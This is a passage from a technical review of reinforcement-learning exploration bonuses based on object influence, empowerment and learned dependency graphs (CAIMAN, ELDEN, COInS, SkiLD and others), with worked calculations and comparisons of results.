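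The built-in rule predicts that the object moves along with the robot if the robot is close to it and moving towards it, and otherwise stays where it is. For example, if a robot moves straight at a nearby box at 0.5 metres per second, the rule predicts that the box moves 0.1 metres in one 0.2-second step. If the robot moves at 60 degrees to the direction of the box, the rule predicts half that distance. A neural network learns corrections to the rule, for instance for friction and collisions with walls.

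Yuan and colleagues tested CAIMAN in simulation with no walls, one wall and several walls between the object and the target, with three runs per method. With no walls, a simple reward for staying close to the object worked about as well as CAIMAN. With walls, only CAIMAN and a version of RND that used only the object's state had notable success, and CAIMAN's final success rate was higher. Neither the built-in rule nor a fully learned model was enough by itself in these tasks. With ordinary RND, which uses the full state, the agent wandered aimlessly in all three tasks. Much of the benefit may therefore come from restricting the bonus to the object, and a smaller part from measuring influence instead of novelty.

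The learned corrections also made learning much faster when reused in a harder version of the one-wall task with random target positions. The researchers ran the trained policies on a real robot, which pushed a 5.5-kilogram box to its target and around an obstacle without further training. A motion capture system tracked the robot and the box, so this test didn't show whether the robot could find the box with its own sensors.

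*ContactExplorer* (2026) rewards a robot hand for new patterns of contact, meaning which fingers touch which regions of the object. It argues that a reward for new distances between hand and object may not lead to any touching, and that force readings are too noisy to use. The contact reward distinguishes between different ways of holding the object, but it doesn't measure whether a touch can move the object.

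### Empowerment and influence over one object

Influence over the next step is closely related to empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed at the University of Hertfordshire in 2005. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of h actions and what the agent observes afterwards. "Largest possible" means that the formula uses whichever probabilities for the action sequences give the highest value, instead of treating all actions as equally likely. If every action has a certain outcome, this reduces to counting:

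empowerment = log₂(number of different outcomes the agent can reach in h steps)

Eight possible outcomes give 3 bits of empowerment, and two give 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. Empowerment normally covers the whole environment, so an agent can increase it just by moving to an open space where it has more places to go.

Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi (2023), in *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced object empowerment, which counts only the different states of a chosen object. They used it to compare two tools for moving a can around a grid. A broom can only push the can, while the can sticks to a picker and moves with it. With a one-step horizon, object empowerment reached 3 bits next to the picker and 1 bit next to the broom. Ordinary empowerment was the same for both tools because it also counted the tool's positions, and it didn't change when the can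 was far away.

Object empowerment over three steps, averaged over all states, was 0.52 bits with the picker, 0.28 with the broom and 0.23 with no tool. The agents also learned faster with the picker. With the broom, a bonus for object empowerment reduced the average training time from 52,872 episodes to 37,658.

*Object Empowerment*, Rasheed's doctoral thesis (2026), compares more bonuses in a task where the agent starts in a corridor and has to move the can to a bin. Pushing the can there takes at least 18 steps, while leaving the corridor to fetch the picker first takes 15. The table shows how many episodes each agent needed, averaged over ten runs, to find the shorter solution reliably.

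| Bonus | Episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 37,200 |
| State count | 17,692 |
| Object empowerment and state count | 13,514 |
| Empowerment over the whole environment | 12,559 |
| Object empowerment | 11,494 |

Object empowerment did best, but it beat ordinary empowerment by only about 8%. The 2023 paper reported a much smaller benefit in what appears to be the same task, with 28,841 episodes for object empowerment compared with 37,438 without a bonus. The bonus weight differed slightly, at 0.07 in the paper and 0.1 in the thesis, but it is unclear why the benefit was so much larger in the thesis.

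*Object Empowerment-Driven Tool Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Rasheed, Polani and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to several tools and objects in MiniHack. Its program calculates each tool's average influence over the objects in the task and picks the tool with the highest value. In one task, the agent had to destroy a boulder and a door. A wand could destroy both, an axe only the door, and a tin opener and a katana neither, so the program picked the wand. Agents with a bonus for the wand's object empowerment learned to destroy both objects, while agents without it often destroyed only one. However, the program calculated the bonus from the game's true rules, and the bonus led the agent to the right tool. Agents without the bonus had no such information, and the experiments didn't include curiosity or RND.

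The thesis also uses object empowerment to describe how tools differ. Latency is the number of steps before a tool can affect an object. For a boulder in the corner of a grid, the longest latency was 12 steps with a wand, which works at a distance, and 20 with a pickaxe. Persistence is whether the influence lasts. A key can lock and unlock a door repeatedly, so the agent keeps 1 bit of influence over the door, but an axe destroys the door and leaves the agent with 0 bits. Reliability is the influence that remains when a tool sometimes fails. For three pickers that failed 0%, 15% and 90% of the time, the highest values next to the tool were 4.9, 3.8 and 2.4 bits. The averages over all states were almost equal, between 0.65 and 0.70 bits, because the agent isn't using a tool in most states.

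### Delayed and indirect effects

Causal action influence measures effects only one step ahead, so it misses effects that take longer. In DoorKey, the agent's influence over the door is positive only when the agent faces the door with the key in hand. If one of five equally likely actions then opens the door, the influence is 0.50 nats. In all other states the influence is zero, even when the agent picks up the key, so a bonus for influence over the door would not help the agent find the key. The designer could add a bonus for influence over the key, but would need to know that the key matters.

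Looking further ahead can solve this. In Rasheed's corridor task, object empowerment over one or two steps gave no marked improvement, because it was positive only near the can and didn't lead the agent to the picker. Over six steps, it reached 4.3 bits next to the picker and 3.6 next to the can, so the agent had a reason to fetch the picker first. A longer horizon can also capture indirect effects. In one MiniHack task, the agent had to use an axe or a key to get through a door before it could push a boulder. Neither tool acts on the boulder, but both had positive influence over it when calculated over at least seven steps.

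The exact calculation takes exponentially more computation as the number of steps grows. The corridor task has eight actions, so there are 8⁶ = 262,144 sequences of six actions. Rasheed lists sampling and learned approximations as alternatives that take less computation, but his experiments relied on known rules. ELDEN, a 2023 method, instead measures influence between objects, such as a key and a door. Its designers compared it with causal action influence.

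### Control over the easiest object

An agent that maximises influence has a reason to seek out whatever is easiest to control. A door that is either intact or destroyed gives at most 1 bit of influence, while a boulder that the agent can push to eight different places gives 3. If the designer sets the bonus to the sum of the two, the agent gets a larger bonus by staying near the boulder, even if the task is to get through the door. Destroying the door with the axe would also end the agent's influence over it, so the bonus can discourage the action the task requires.

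The reward also doesn't fade. An arm holding a block in the air has influence over it at every step, so the agent can collect the reward until the episode ends. Corcoll and colleagues' objection to rewarding an agent for standing beside a box applies here too, because the agent can earn the reward without changing anything. In practice, Seitzer and colleagues' agent did more than wait beside the block, probably because a firm grip gives more control than being within reach.

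Rasheed and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a tool with great influence over an object may be useless for a task, because it may not be able to produce the state the task requires. They argue that broad control is still worth practising when the agent doesn't yet know its task. For a known task, the designer can choose the object and keep the bonus for influence small. This worked for CAIMAN, even though walls reduce the robot's influence over the object and the bonus alone would therefore favour open floor. Using influence only to select episodes for replay avoids the problem more fully, because the agent receives no reward for control.

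### Control without new information

The alarm machine that Viteri and colleagues analysed in October 2026 shows that an agent can have a great deal of control and learn little from it. The agent has to choose at the start between inspecting the machine, to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, and keeping the display on. Display steps alternate with alarm steps. While the display is on, the agent can choose which of two digits appears next, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment on each display step. It has none on alarm steps, because no action affects the alarm, and none once the display is off. If the agent inspects with probability q, its long-run average empowerment is

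(1 − q)/2 bits per step

Average empowerment is highest when q = 0, so every policy that maximises it skips the inspection. The same is true for discounted rewards and for action sequences of any fixed length, so looking further ahead doesn't help.

Viteri and colleagues call one policy more informative than another if its record of actions and observations is enough to simulate the other's record, but not the reverse. An agent that inspected the machine can simulate playing with it, because it knows the rule for the display and can generate the digits and colours itself, and it observes the same alarm signals. An agent that played can't work out what the inspection would have revealed. However long the alarm has been silent, it may ring later or never ring, so in the worst case the agent can only guess.

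Restricting empowerment to one object would not solve this. Rewarding influence over the display leads to the same choice, and influence over the alarm is always zero, so rewarding it gives the agent no reason to inspect. Rewarding information works better. The paper proves that a more informative policy always gains more total information if the environment could work in only finitely many ways, the agent gives each some initial probability, and rewards are undiscounted.

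*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) takes a more favourable view of empowerment, arguing that learning an accurate causal model increases it and that increasing it improves the model. For example, someone who discovers that a stick moves the objects it touches can use it to pull in something out of reach. This conflicts less with the alarm result than it seems to, because discovering what the stick does increases control, while the agent at the display uses control it already had. Rewarding only gains in control would not keep the agent at the display, but it wouldn't lead the agent to inspect the machine either, since knowing whether the alarm will ring gives it no new control.

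## Finding which objects affect each other

Causal action influence measures what the agent's next action can do to an object, so it doesn't measure what one object does to another. *ELDEN* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to cook a meatball in a pot on a stove. An agent that seeks control has a reason to keep holding the pot, because it loses control of both the pot and the meatball when it lets go. An agent that seeks surprises learns to move its arm, then the pot, and then keeps rolling the meatball around, because the meatball's path is hard to predict. Neither has much reason to leave the pot on the stove, which it must do to cook the meatball.

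ELDEN (Exploration via Local Dependencies) rewards the agent for being uncertain about whether one object affects another, not about how it does so. Once the agent knows that the pot moves the meatball, it earns no more reward for learning exactly how the meatball rolls, but it can still earn reward by finding out whether the stove affects the meatball.

### How ELDEN builds a dependency graph

ELDEN requires a factored state. At each time step, it estimates a local dependency graph, which has an arrow from object i to object j if the current state of i affects the next state of j. The graph contains only the interactions taking place at that moment. A graph of all possible dependencies would have arrows between nearly all objects, because almost any object might affect any other over a long enough period.

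The method is inspired by the but-for test: would the meatball have become hot but for the state of the stove? Nobody can replay the same moment with a different stove, so ELDEN trains a neural network to predict each object's next state and calculates how the prediction would change. It uses a partial derivative, which is the change in the output per unit of change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. ELDEN draws an arrow from i to j if

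| ∂p(next state of j) / ∂(state of i) | ≥ ε

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the next state that actually occurred, and ε is a threshold. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.600 that the meatball will be cooked at the next step, and increasing the stove's variable by 0.01 raises it to 0.602. The derivative is 0.002/0.01 = 0.2, far above the threshold of 0.0003 that Hu and colleagues used when training agents.

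Taken literally, the formula can miss real causes of changes in continuous quantities such as position. ELDEN predicts these as a bell curve. When a prediction is perfectly accurate, the actual value is at the peak, where the curve is flat, so the derivative is zero. Hu and colleagues also describe taking the derivative of the predicted state itself, which would avoid this problem.

A network trained on limited data can also have large derivatives for objects that don't matter. ELDEN discourages this with a regulariser, an extra penalty in the training loss:

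loss = −log p(next state of j) + λ × sum of the absolute derivatives

Training now penalizes large derivatives, so a derivative tends to stay large only if it improves the prediction. The best value of λ ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01, depending on the task.

Grid worlds pose another difficulty because their variables take discrete values, and a derivative requires values in between. ELDEN fills the gaps with Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples. If the sink is off and the rag stays dry in one example, and the sink is on and the rag gets wet in another, a 70:30 blend has a sink that is 0.3 on and a rag with a 30% chance of being wet. These artificial examples help the network's predictions change smoothly between the two real cases.

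Both additions were important in CarWash, a grid-world task with a sink, a rag and a dirty car. Hu and colleagues measured how well the derivatives separated real dependencies from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.44 with neither addition, 0.54 with Mixup alone and 0.78 with both.

### The reward for disagreement

ELDEN trains five prediction networks and derives a graph from each. For every possible arrow, it calculates the variance across the five graphs, counting a present arrow as 1 and an absent one as 0. If a fraction q of the graphs contain the arrow, the variance is q(1 − q), which is zero when all or none of them contain it. The intrinsic reward is the average of these variances.

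Suppose the robot has just put the pot on the stove and switched the stove on. The next table covers only the arm, the stove and the meatball, and leaves out arrows from an object to itself.

| Possible arrow | Networks that draw it | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| arm → stove | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| arm → meatball | 1 of 5 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| stove → meatball | 2 of 5 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| stove → arm | 0 of 5 | 0 |
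| meatball → arm | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| meatball → stove | 0 of 5 | 0 |

The reward is (0.16 + 0.24)/6 = 0.067. Most of it comes from the stove and the meatball, although the robot is no longer touching the meatball. Ordinary reinforcement learning then passes some of the credit back to the earlier actions, such as putting down the pot.

After enough experience, all five of ELDEN's networks predict that the stove heats the meatball and the arm does not, and the reward falls to zero. RIDE would continue to reward changes in the meatball. ELDEN is also less likely to get stuck on random outcomes than an agent rewarded for surprise, because its networks can all detect that the pot affects the meatball, even though they may never predict where the meatball will roll.

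Because the bonus is an average over all possible arrows, each arrow counts for less as the number of objects grows. With three objects and six possible arrows, a variance of 0.24 for one arrow adds 0.04 to the bonus. With ten objects and 90 possible arrows, the same variance adds less than 0.003. The designer may therefore have to adjust the bonus's weight. In CarWash, weights from 1 to 10 worked well, but at 0.1 the bonus was too small to learn from, and at 100 it overwhelmed the task reward.

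### How accurate are the graphs?

To test the graphs, Hu and colleagues trained the networks on 500,000 recorded transitions and compared the detected dependencies with those in the simulator over 50 new episodes. At most 3% of the possible dependencies were active. They compared ELDEN's derivatives with attention weights, which indicate how much a network draws on each input, and with pointwise mutual information:

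log [ p(next state of j, given all objects) / p(next state of j, given all objects except i) ]

This measure is large if leaving out object i makes the prediction much worse. It takes about N times as much computation as computing the derivatives, where N is the number of objects, because the network has to make a separate prediction without each one.

The table gives ROC AUC and F1 scores. ROC AUC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen active dependency above a randomly chosen inactive one. F1, computed at the best possible threshold, combines the share of detected dependencies that are real with the share of real dependencies that the method detects.

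| Method | Thawing: ROC AUC / F1 | CarWash: ROC AUC / F1 | Kitchen: ROC AUC / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELDEN's derivatives | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.25 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.60 / 0.28 |
| Attention weights | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.22 |

ELDEN has the best ROC AUC in every task but not the best F1 in Thawing, Kitchen or CarWash. In CarWash, mutual information has a clearly higher F1. Every method scores low in Kitchen. With 60 active dependencies out of 2,000 possible ones, an F1 of 0.25 could mean that a method reports 60 dependencies, of which only 15 are active, and misses the other 45 active ones.

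A reward based on disagreement can tolerate some of these errors. The variance is zero when all five networks make the same error, so a dependency they all miss earns the agent no reward, and a false one they all report adds nothing to the reward. Errors that differ between networks are a bigger problem. Kitchen has six objects, counting the arm and the stove's switch, which gives 30 possible arrows. If each network independently reported 2% of the inactive arrows, the false alarms would add about 0.015 to the average reward, compared with 0.008 for one real dependency on which the networks were split two to three. This would make learning noisier, but it would mislead the agent only if false alarms were more common in some states than in others.

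The scores also don't measure accuracy during exploration. The recorded transitions came from a scripted policy that exposed every possible dependency. An exploring agent has to train the networks on its own much narrower experience, so its early graphs are probably less accurate. But the choice of detector may not matter much. When Hu and colleagues replaced the derivatives with pointwise mutual information in Kitchen, the agent still learned the task.

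### Results on four tasks

Hu and colleagues tested ELDEN on four tasks with sparse rewards:

- **Thawing:** take a frozen fish out of the refrigerator and put it in the sink.
- **CarWash:** soak a rag in the sink, clean the car with it, then wash the rag with soap in a bucket.
- **2D Minecraft:** build a bridge across a river and make the tools needed to collect a gem.
- **Kitchen:** melt butter in a pot on the stove, add the meatball, then turn off the stove. The meatball overcooks if the butter hasn't melted first.

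The agents chose among ready-made skills, such as moving to the pot, grasping or toggling a switch, so they had to learn the right order but didn't have to learn the individual movements. The researchers compared ELDEN with causal action influence, a bonus for prediction error, a bonus for disagreement between predictions, and no bonus. All agents learned with PPO, and each method had three runs per task.

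ELDEN was the only method that ever completed CarWash, 2D Minecraft or Kitchen. In Thawing it had no significant advantage, and the bonus for prediction error led to faster learning. The researchers expected this because Thawing has few steps and few dependencies between objects.

On the harder tasks, the agent learned to succeed most of the time in two of the three ELDEN runs and failed in the third. Two successes in three runs is weak evidence by itself, but the four other methods had no successes in twelve runs. If all fifteen runs had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of both successes being ELDEN's would have been 3/105, or about 3%. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, though three runs are too few to estimate how often ELDEN fails. The researchers did not compare ELDEN with RND, RIDE or C-BET.

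ELDEN also needs careful tuning. In CarWash, a badly chosen derivative threshold made learning fail completely. If the threshold is too high, none of the networks predicts any arrows, and if it is too low, they all predict every arrow. Either way the networks agree, so the agent receives no reward. In Kitchen, ELDEN worked only if the networks trained more often on transitions they had predicted badly. Some interactions, such as frying the meatball in butter, are so rare at first that the networks would otherwise take too long to learn them.

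### Discovering interactions or mastering them

ELDEN encourages an agent to find out which objects interact more than to learn to handle any of them well. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail in a task that requires precision, such as turning the meatball to a particular angle. The graph is the same at every angle, so the agent gets no intrinsic reward for practising.

They demonstrated a mild version of this problem in an empty MiniGrid room, where the agent only had to reach a particular cell. An agent with a bonus for prediction error learned faster than one using ELDEN, which still learned faster than an agent with no bonus. They suggest combining the two bonuses. That might give the agent a reason both to discover that the pot moves the meatball and to practise moving it, but it could also bring back the endless rolling.

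Like C-BET, ELDEN doesn't check who caused a change. If two balls collide without the agent's involvement and the networks disagree about the collision, the agent earns reward for being present. This probably made little difference in the four tasks, where most changes began with the agent. On a busy street, it could lead the agent to watch rather than act.

### Testing an arrow by changing or removing an object

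A later system gives a similar reward but also checks its arrows by experiment. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, use the example of a door that opens when pushed if it is unlocked, but not if it is locked. Their system sorts states into a small number of groups and learns a separate graph for each. One network gives each arrow a probability q, and the agent's reward is the sum of the arrows' entropies:

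entropy = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

An arrow with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.1 contributes 0.33. As with ELDEN's variance, the reward is highest when the evidence for and against an arrow is balanced. The system then sets one variable to a new value and checks whether the predictions for other variables change.

In a simulated chemistry task with two corrupted variables, agents that planned with the learned model earned an average reward of 13.8, compared with 11.2 for the best rival method, but results across the eight runs varied by more than this difference. In a task with a robot arm and magnets, the new method scored 3.19 and the best rival 2.85. Experiments that set variables directly are easier to run in a simulator, where a program can set "door open" to true, than in a real room, where a robot has to open the door. Zhao and colleagues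 note that some states may be impossible to reach.

Another weakness of derivatives is that they measure only the effects of small changes. If a pot stands in the middle of a hot plate, moving the plate by a millimetre barely affects the meatball in the pot, so the derivative with respect to the plate's position is close to zero, even though removing the plate would stop the cooking.

In *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) define object i as interacting with object j if j's observed next state would have had a different probability without i. A network predicts j's next state with and without i, and the algorithm reports an interaction if the difference between the observed state's two log-probabilities exceeds a threshold. Suppose a blue ball bounces off a red one. If the network gives the blue ball's new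 velocity a probability of 0.8 with the red ball and 0.1 without it, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.1 ≈ 2.08. With a threshold of 1, this counts as an interaction.

The network ideally trains on some episodes with objects missing, but most environments don't provide these. Chuck and colleagues simulate them by looking for moments when an object's behavior can be predicted from its own state alone, for instance when it keeps its velocity. At such moments, they randomly delete other objects from the input, assuming those objects had no effect. This works for collisions but could miss steady support. A block resting on a table behaves predictably, so the method could treat the table as irrelevant, even though the block would fall without it.

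They compared the removal test with derivatives, attention weights and JACI, a method that *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) introduced to find the causes of particular events. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on test sets in which half the cases were interactions, so random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The kitchen is different from the one in the ELDEN experiments.

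| Environment | Removal test | Derivatives | Attention weights | JACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two colliding shapes | 4.5% | 13.7% | 28.6% | 15.3% |
| Air hockey with a robot | 11.3% | 47.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Pushing a block with a robot arm | 5.1% | 40.9% | 43.7% | 6.2% |
| Robot in a kitchen | 7.2% | 34.6% | 21.8% | 19.7% |

The derivatives did little better than guessing in air hockey and block pushing, which is a serious weakness for ELDEN's detector. However, the correct answers in these environments came from physical contacts, so the test did not cover influences such as a stove's heat.

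The removal test's low error rates are also less impressive when interactions are rare, and in many of these environments interactions occur in only 0.01% to 0.5% of steps. Suppose 50 of 10,000 steps contain an interaction, and the method is wrong 7.2% of the time both in steps with an interaction and in steps without one. It would find about 46 of the 50 interactions but also report about 716 false ones, so only 6% of its reports would be correct.

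Chuck and colleagues used the detector to select training data rather than to compute a reward. Their agents learned with hindsight relabelling, a 2017 technique that treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever the agent did achieve. If a robot should push a block to the door but leaves it by the window, the algorithm trains the robot as though the window had been the goal. But it does the same when the robot never touches the block, which teaches the robot to leave the block alone. Their method, HInt, keeps an attempt only if a chain of interactions links the agent's actions to the block. It also requires a minimum number of interactions, which may help screen out the detector's false alarms.

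HInt learned at least as fast as the other methods, including ELDEN and causal action influence, in all the tasks, and up to four times as fast in some. In four of the environments, detected interactions worked about as well as true contacts, and sometimes better. The researchers suggest that the detector may ignore contacts that barely move the object. The chain also removes the spectator problem, because a collision that the agent did not set off has no link to its actions.

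Even a perfect prediction model can't always determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove in *WhatIf* that two environments can have the same outcome probabilities for every action but different answers to this question. For example, suppose a robot can toss a coin with its left or right hand. In one environment, the coin would have landed the same way with either hand, and in the other it would always have landed the opposite way if the robot had used its other hand. Each hand gives heads half the time in both environments, so no record of tosses can distinguish them. ELDEN and the removal test compare probabilities, so they would find no effect of the hand in either environment. Comparing probabilities is enough to detect which objects change the odds, but not to determine whether an object changed a particular random outcome. *WhatIf*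 proposes predicting outcomes under several actions with the same underlying randomness and rebuilding the dependency graph for each action, but it reports no experimental results.

### Dependency graphs from images

ELDEN and the removal test both start from a list of objects and their variables. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) extended local graphs to images in *SPARTAN*, and argued that ELDEN's penalty on derivatives takes too much computation beyond simple states. Their network converts each object in the image into a vector and predicts its next vector from the others. Ordinary attention weights don't reliably show which objects matter, because a network can give some weight to irrelevant objects without making its predictions worse. SPARTAN instead uses gates that are either open or closed, and is trained to close as many as possible while predicting about as accurately as a fully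 connected network.

In a version of the game Pong, SPARTAN's graphs had 1.5 wrong arrows on average, compared with 6.4 for graphs based on ordinary attention. In a physics simulation with balls, ladders and cannons, the figures were 1.2 and 6.3. The comparison favored ordinary attention, because Lei and colleagues used the correct graphs to choose its threshold. But they also gave both networks the outline of every object, so neither had to do the hardest part of working from images, which is finding the objects. They did not test the graphs as a source of intrinsic reward.

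*Causal-JEPA* (2026) hides whole objects during training, so the network has to predict them from the objects that influence them. It argues that the best solutions can then concentrate attention on the influencing objects, without a separate step to estimate a graph.

*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds both the objects and their interactions, using existing networks trained on large image collections. In tests with moving shapes, its graphs of these interactions were consistently more accurate than those based on attention weights. Replacing the learned graph with one that linked every object to every other reduced the success rate on a set of household robot tasks from 81% to 63%. The learned interactions transfer mainly to the kinds of object in the training data, so a robot that has learned what a stove does to a pot might have to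 learn from scratch what a microwave does.

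## Building skills from object interactions

ELDEN encourages an agent to discover interactions more than to master them. Several later methods turn each interaction into a skill, a policy that the agent can use like a single action. A skill has a goal, such as "hit the ball up and to the left", and runs until it reaches that goal or a time limit. A higher-level policy chooses among the skills, so it makes far fewer decisions than a policy that chooses every movement.

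### Detecting an interaction by comparing two predictions

*Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains* introduced Chain of Interaction Skills (COInS) in 2023. COInS adapts a test that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. In this test, one data series "Granger-causes" another if the first significantly improves predictions of the second.

To test whether the paddle affects the ball in the game Breakout, COInS trains two networks. The passive model predicts the ball's next state from the ball alone, while the active model also receives the paddle's state. COInS reports an interaction at a particular step if

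log p(next ball state, given the ball) < 0, and

log p(next ball state, given the ball and the paddle) > 2

The designer sets the two thresholds. The values can exceed zero because p is a probability density, which can be greater than 1.

| Event | Passive model | Active model | Paddle–ball interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball flies through empty space | accurate | accurate | no |
| Ball bounces off the paddle | inaccurate | accurate | yes |
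| Ball bounces off a block | inaccurate | inaccurate | no |

A Granger test normally averages over all the data, which would hide rare interactions. When the agent acts at random, the ball hits the paddle about once in 1,000 steps. If knowing the paddle's position raised the log-probability by 6 at each bounce and made no difference otherwise, the average gain would be 0.006. COInS averages over only the detected interactions, which gives 6.

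Better prediction doesn't prove that one object affects another, and the agent's behavior can hide a real effect. If a skilled player always moved the paddle under the ball, the ball would bounce whenever it came down, and the passive model could predict the bounce without any information about the paddle. COInS therefore trains the passive model on data in which the paddle moves without regard to the ball.

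The detector also needed a training rule that gave extra weight to badly predicted moments when the two objects were close together. Without this rule, it missed 7% of bounces and reported a false one in 0.24% of steps. In a million steps with 1,000 bounces, it would find 930 but also report 2,400 false ones. With the rule, it would find 997 and report 22 false ones.

### From action to paddle to ball

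COInS builds its skills in a chain, starting from the agent's basic actions:

1. **Action to paddle.** After a batch of random actions, COInS detects that the actions move the paddle. Only the paddle's horizontal position changes, so the possible goals are horizontal positions. The agent learns to reach any of them in about 10,000 steps.
2. **Paddle to ball.** The agent moves the paddle to random positions. After about 80,000 more steps, COInS detects that the paddle affects the ball. It then compares the ball after each bounce with the passive model's prediction. The velocity differs clearly and the position hardly at all, so COInS uses only velocity for the goals. The ball can leave the paddle with four different velocities, which gives the skill four goals.
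3. **Ball to blocks.** The chain stops here, because the game has 100 separate blocks and the ball hits each one too rarely for the test to detect it. A relational rule with a variable for "any block" would pool these hits.

The ball skill chooses a position for the paddle rather than a basic action, and the paddle skill moves the paddle there. The agent receives a small penalty at every step until the ball bounces at the requested angle. The ball reaching some velocity isn't enough, because the detector must also register a bounce.

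Within 100,000 steps of training, the ball skill played Breakout well, although it produced the requested angle only about 30% of the time. After about a million steps, that rose to 99.5%. The training did not use the game's own reward.

### Results in Breakout and block pushing

The researchers used their own version of Breakout, with a slower ball, one point for each block and a 10-point penalty for dropping the ball. COInS learned about four times as fast as most of the other methods. Its final score was 99, compared with 85.6 for a standard learner that had trained for more than twice as long. HyPE, a method from 2020, also builds chains of skills. One version of it did nearly as well as COInS. Another learned even faster than COInS, but it learned only one kind of bounce, so it couldn't aim.

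Aiming matters in the variants that the researchers used to test transfer. The next table compares agents that started from scratch, agents that first learned ordinary Breakout and then continued training, and agents that chose among the four COInS bounces. Higher scores are better.

| Variant | From scratch | Continued training | COInS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit one block, with a penalty for each bounce | −5.8 | −5.4 | −3.2 |
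| The same, with ten unbreakable obstacles | −7.1 | −6.1 | −4.2 |
| Hit one large block with a single bounce | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Hit good blocks and avoid bad ones | 2.9 | −7.0 | 3.6 |
| Aim around unbreakable blocks in the centre | −37 | −42 | −12 |
| Hit as close as possible to a chosen block | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The skills transfer because their networks take only the paddle and the ball as input, so a new arrangement of blocks doesn't affect them. The higher-level policy also makes only about one decision for every 70 basic actions, which makes it easier to work out which decision led to a reward. Replacing the learned skills with a perfect bouncing policy improved the results only slightly, so the learned skills were already nearly as good as they needed to be.

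The other test was harder. A robot arm had to push a block to a target across a table on which 15 of 25 squares carried a penalty. Most methods learned never to touch the block, which gave a score of −30. COInS scored −21.6 and often reached the target, though the block sometimes slipped into penalty squares because the pushing skill had no information about them. According to the paper's text, only COInS had real success here, but the final results list about the same score for one version of HyPE. COInS's advantage over methods that ignore interactions is therefore clearer than its advantage over HyPE.

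### Skills that produce a chosen dependency graph

A chain is too restrictive for many household tasks, where an agent may need a rag, a running sink and a bucket of soapy water. *SkiLD* (Wang, Hu et al., 2024) replaces the chain with the kind of local dependency graph that ELDEN uses. Each skill consists of a graph to bring about, such as one with an arrow from the rag to the car, and a number that selects one of several ways to do it.

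With seven objects, there are 56 possible arrows, including those from the action and from each object to itself, and so 2⁵⁶ possible graphs. Most of these can never occur, so SkiLD chooses its targets from graphs that the agent has already produced, at first by accident. It also aims at one object at a time, which leaves at most 7 × 2⁸ = 1,792 targets. Without this simplification, the agents rarely learned even to control their own movement.

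One policy selects the target graph and another tries to produce it. Their rewards are

selection reward = 1 / √(number of times the resulting graph has occurred)

skill reward = 1 + λ ln q if the agent produces the target graph, and 0 otherwise

The selection reward is the standard count bonus, applied to a global count of graphs. In the skill reward, q is the probability that a separate network assigns to the correct variant number, given the resulting state. With λ = 0.5, a recognisable variant with q = 0.9 receives a reward of 0.95, while one with q = 0.25 receives 0.31. This encourages the agent to clean the car in several distinguishable ways.

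Wang and colleagues let agents practise for 10 million steps without a task in a grid world with a car, a rag, a sink, soap and a bucket. They then ran 500 episodes with randomly chosen skills. DIAYN, a 2018 method, rewards skills for leading to distinguishable states, and CSD favours changes that are hard to control. Neither uses interactions. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each event occurred.

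| Event | SkiLD | CSD | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks up or moves the rag | 92.5 | 32.4 | 9.0 |
| Agent turns the sink on or off | 64.8 | 47.9 | 2.5 |
| Sink soaks the rag | 25.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Rag cleans the car | 19.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Soap gets into the bucket | 16.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Bucket cleans the rag | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The other two methods mostly handled objects one at a time. But SkiLD also practised useless interactions. In 56% of episodes, the car blocked the agent's path, which counts as an interaction because the car affects where the agent can go.

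In later training with task rewards, SkiLD outperformed the other methods, including ELDEN and COInS, on nine of ten tasks, with five runs per method. It was the only method to clean the dirty rag or cut a peach with a knife, although it still failed most of the time. Removing the graphs from the skills reduced success in the car environment to zero, while removing the variant numbers reduced it less.

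However, the learned models had difficulty detecting dependencies in two of the four environments, which account for six of the ten tasks, so Wang and colleagues used the correct graphs from the simulator there. The results show that graphs make good goals for skills, but only the other four tasks tested whether an agent could also learn the graphs.

A related method from some of the same researchers almost reverses the objective. DUSDi, which Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, gives each object its own skill component:

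objective = sum over objects i of [ I(object i; component i) − 0.1 × I(all other objects; component i) ]

Here I is mutual information. The agent is rewarded when a component affects its own object and penalized when the component affects anything else. For a driver, one component might control the speed, another the steering and another the headlights, and the agent could use all three at once. Some effects need a tool, and cleaning the car with the rag inevitably changes the rag. The penalty has a small weight of 0.1, so it doesn't discourage such actions altogether. DUSDi significantly outperformed earlier skill-discovery methods on the complex tasks in its own paper. It is probably a better choice when an agent must control several things independently than when one object must act on another.

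### More practice around the moment of contact

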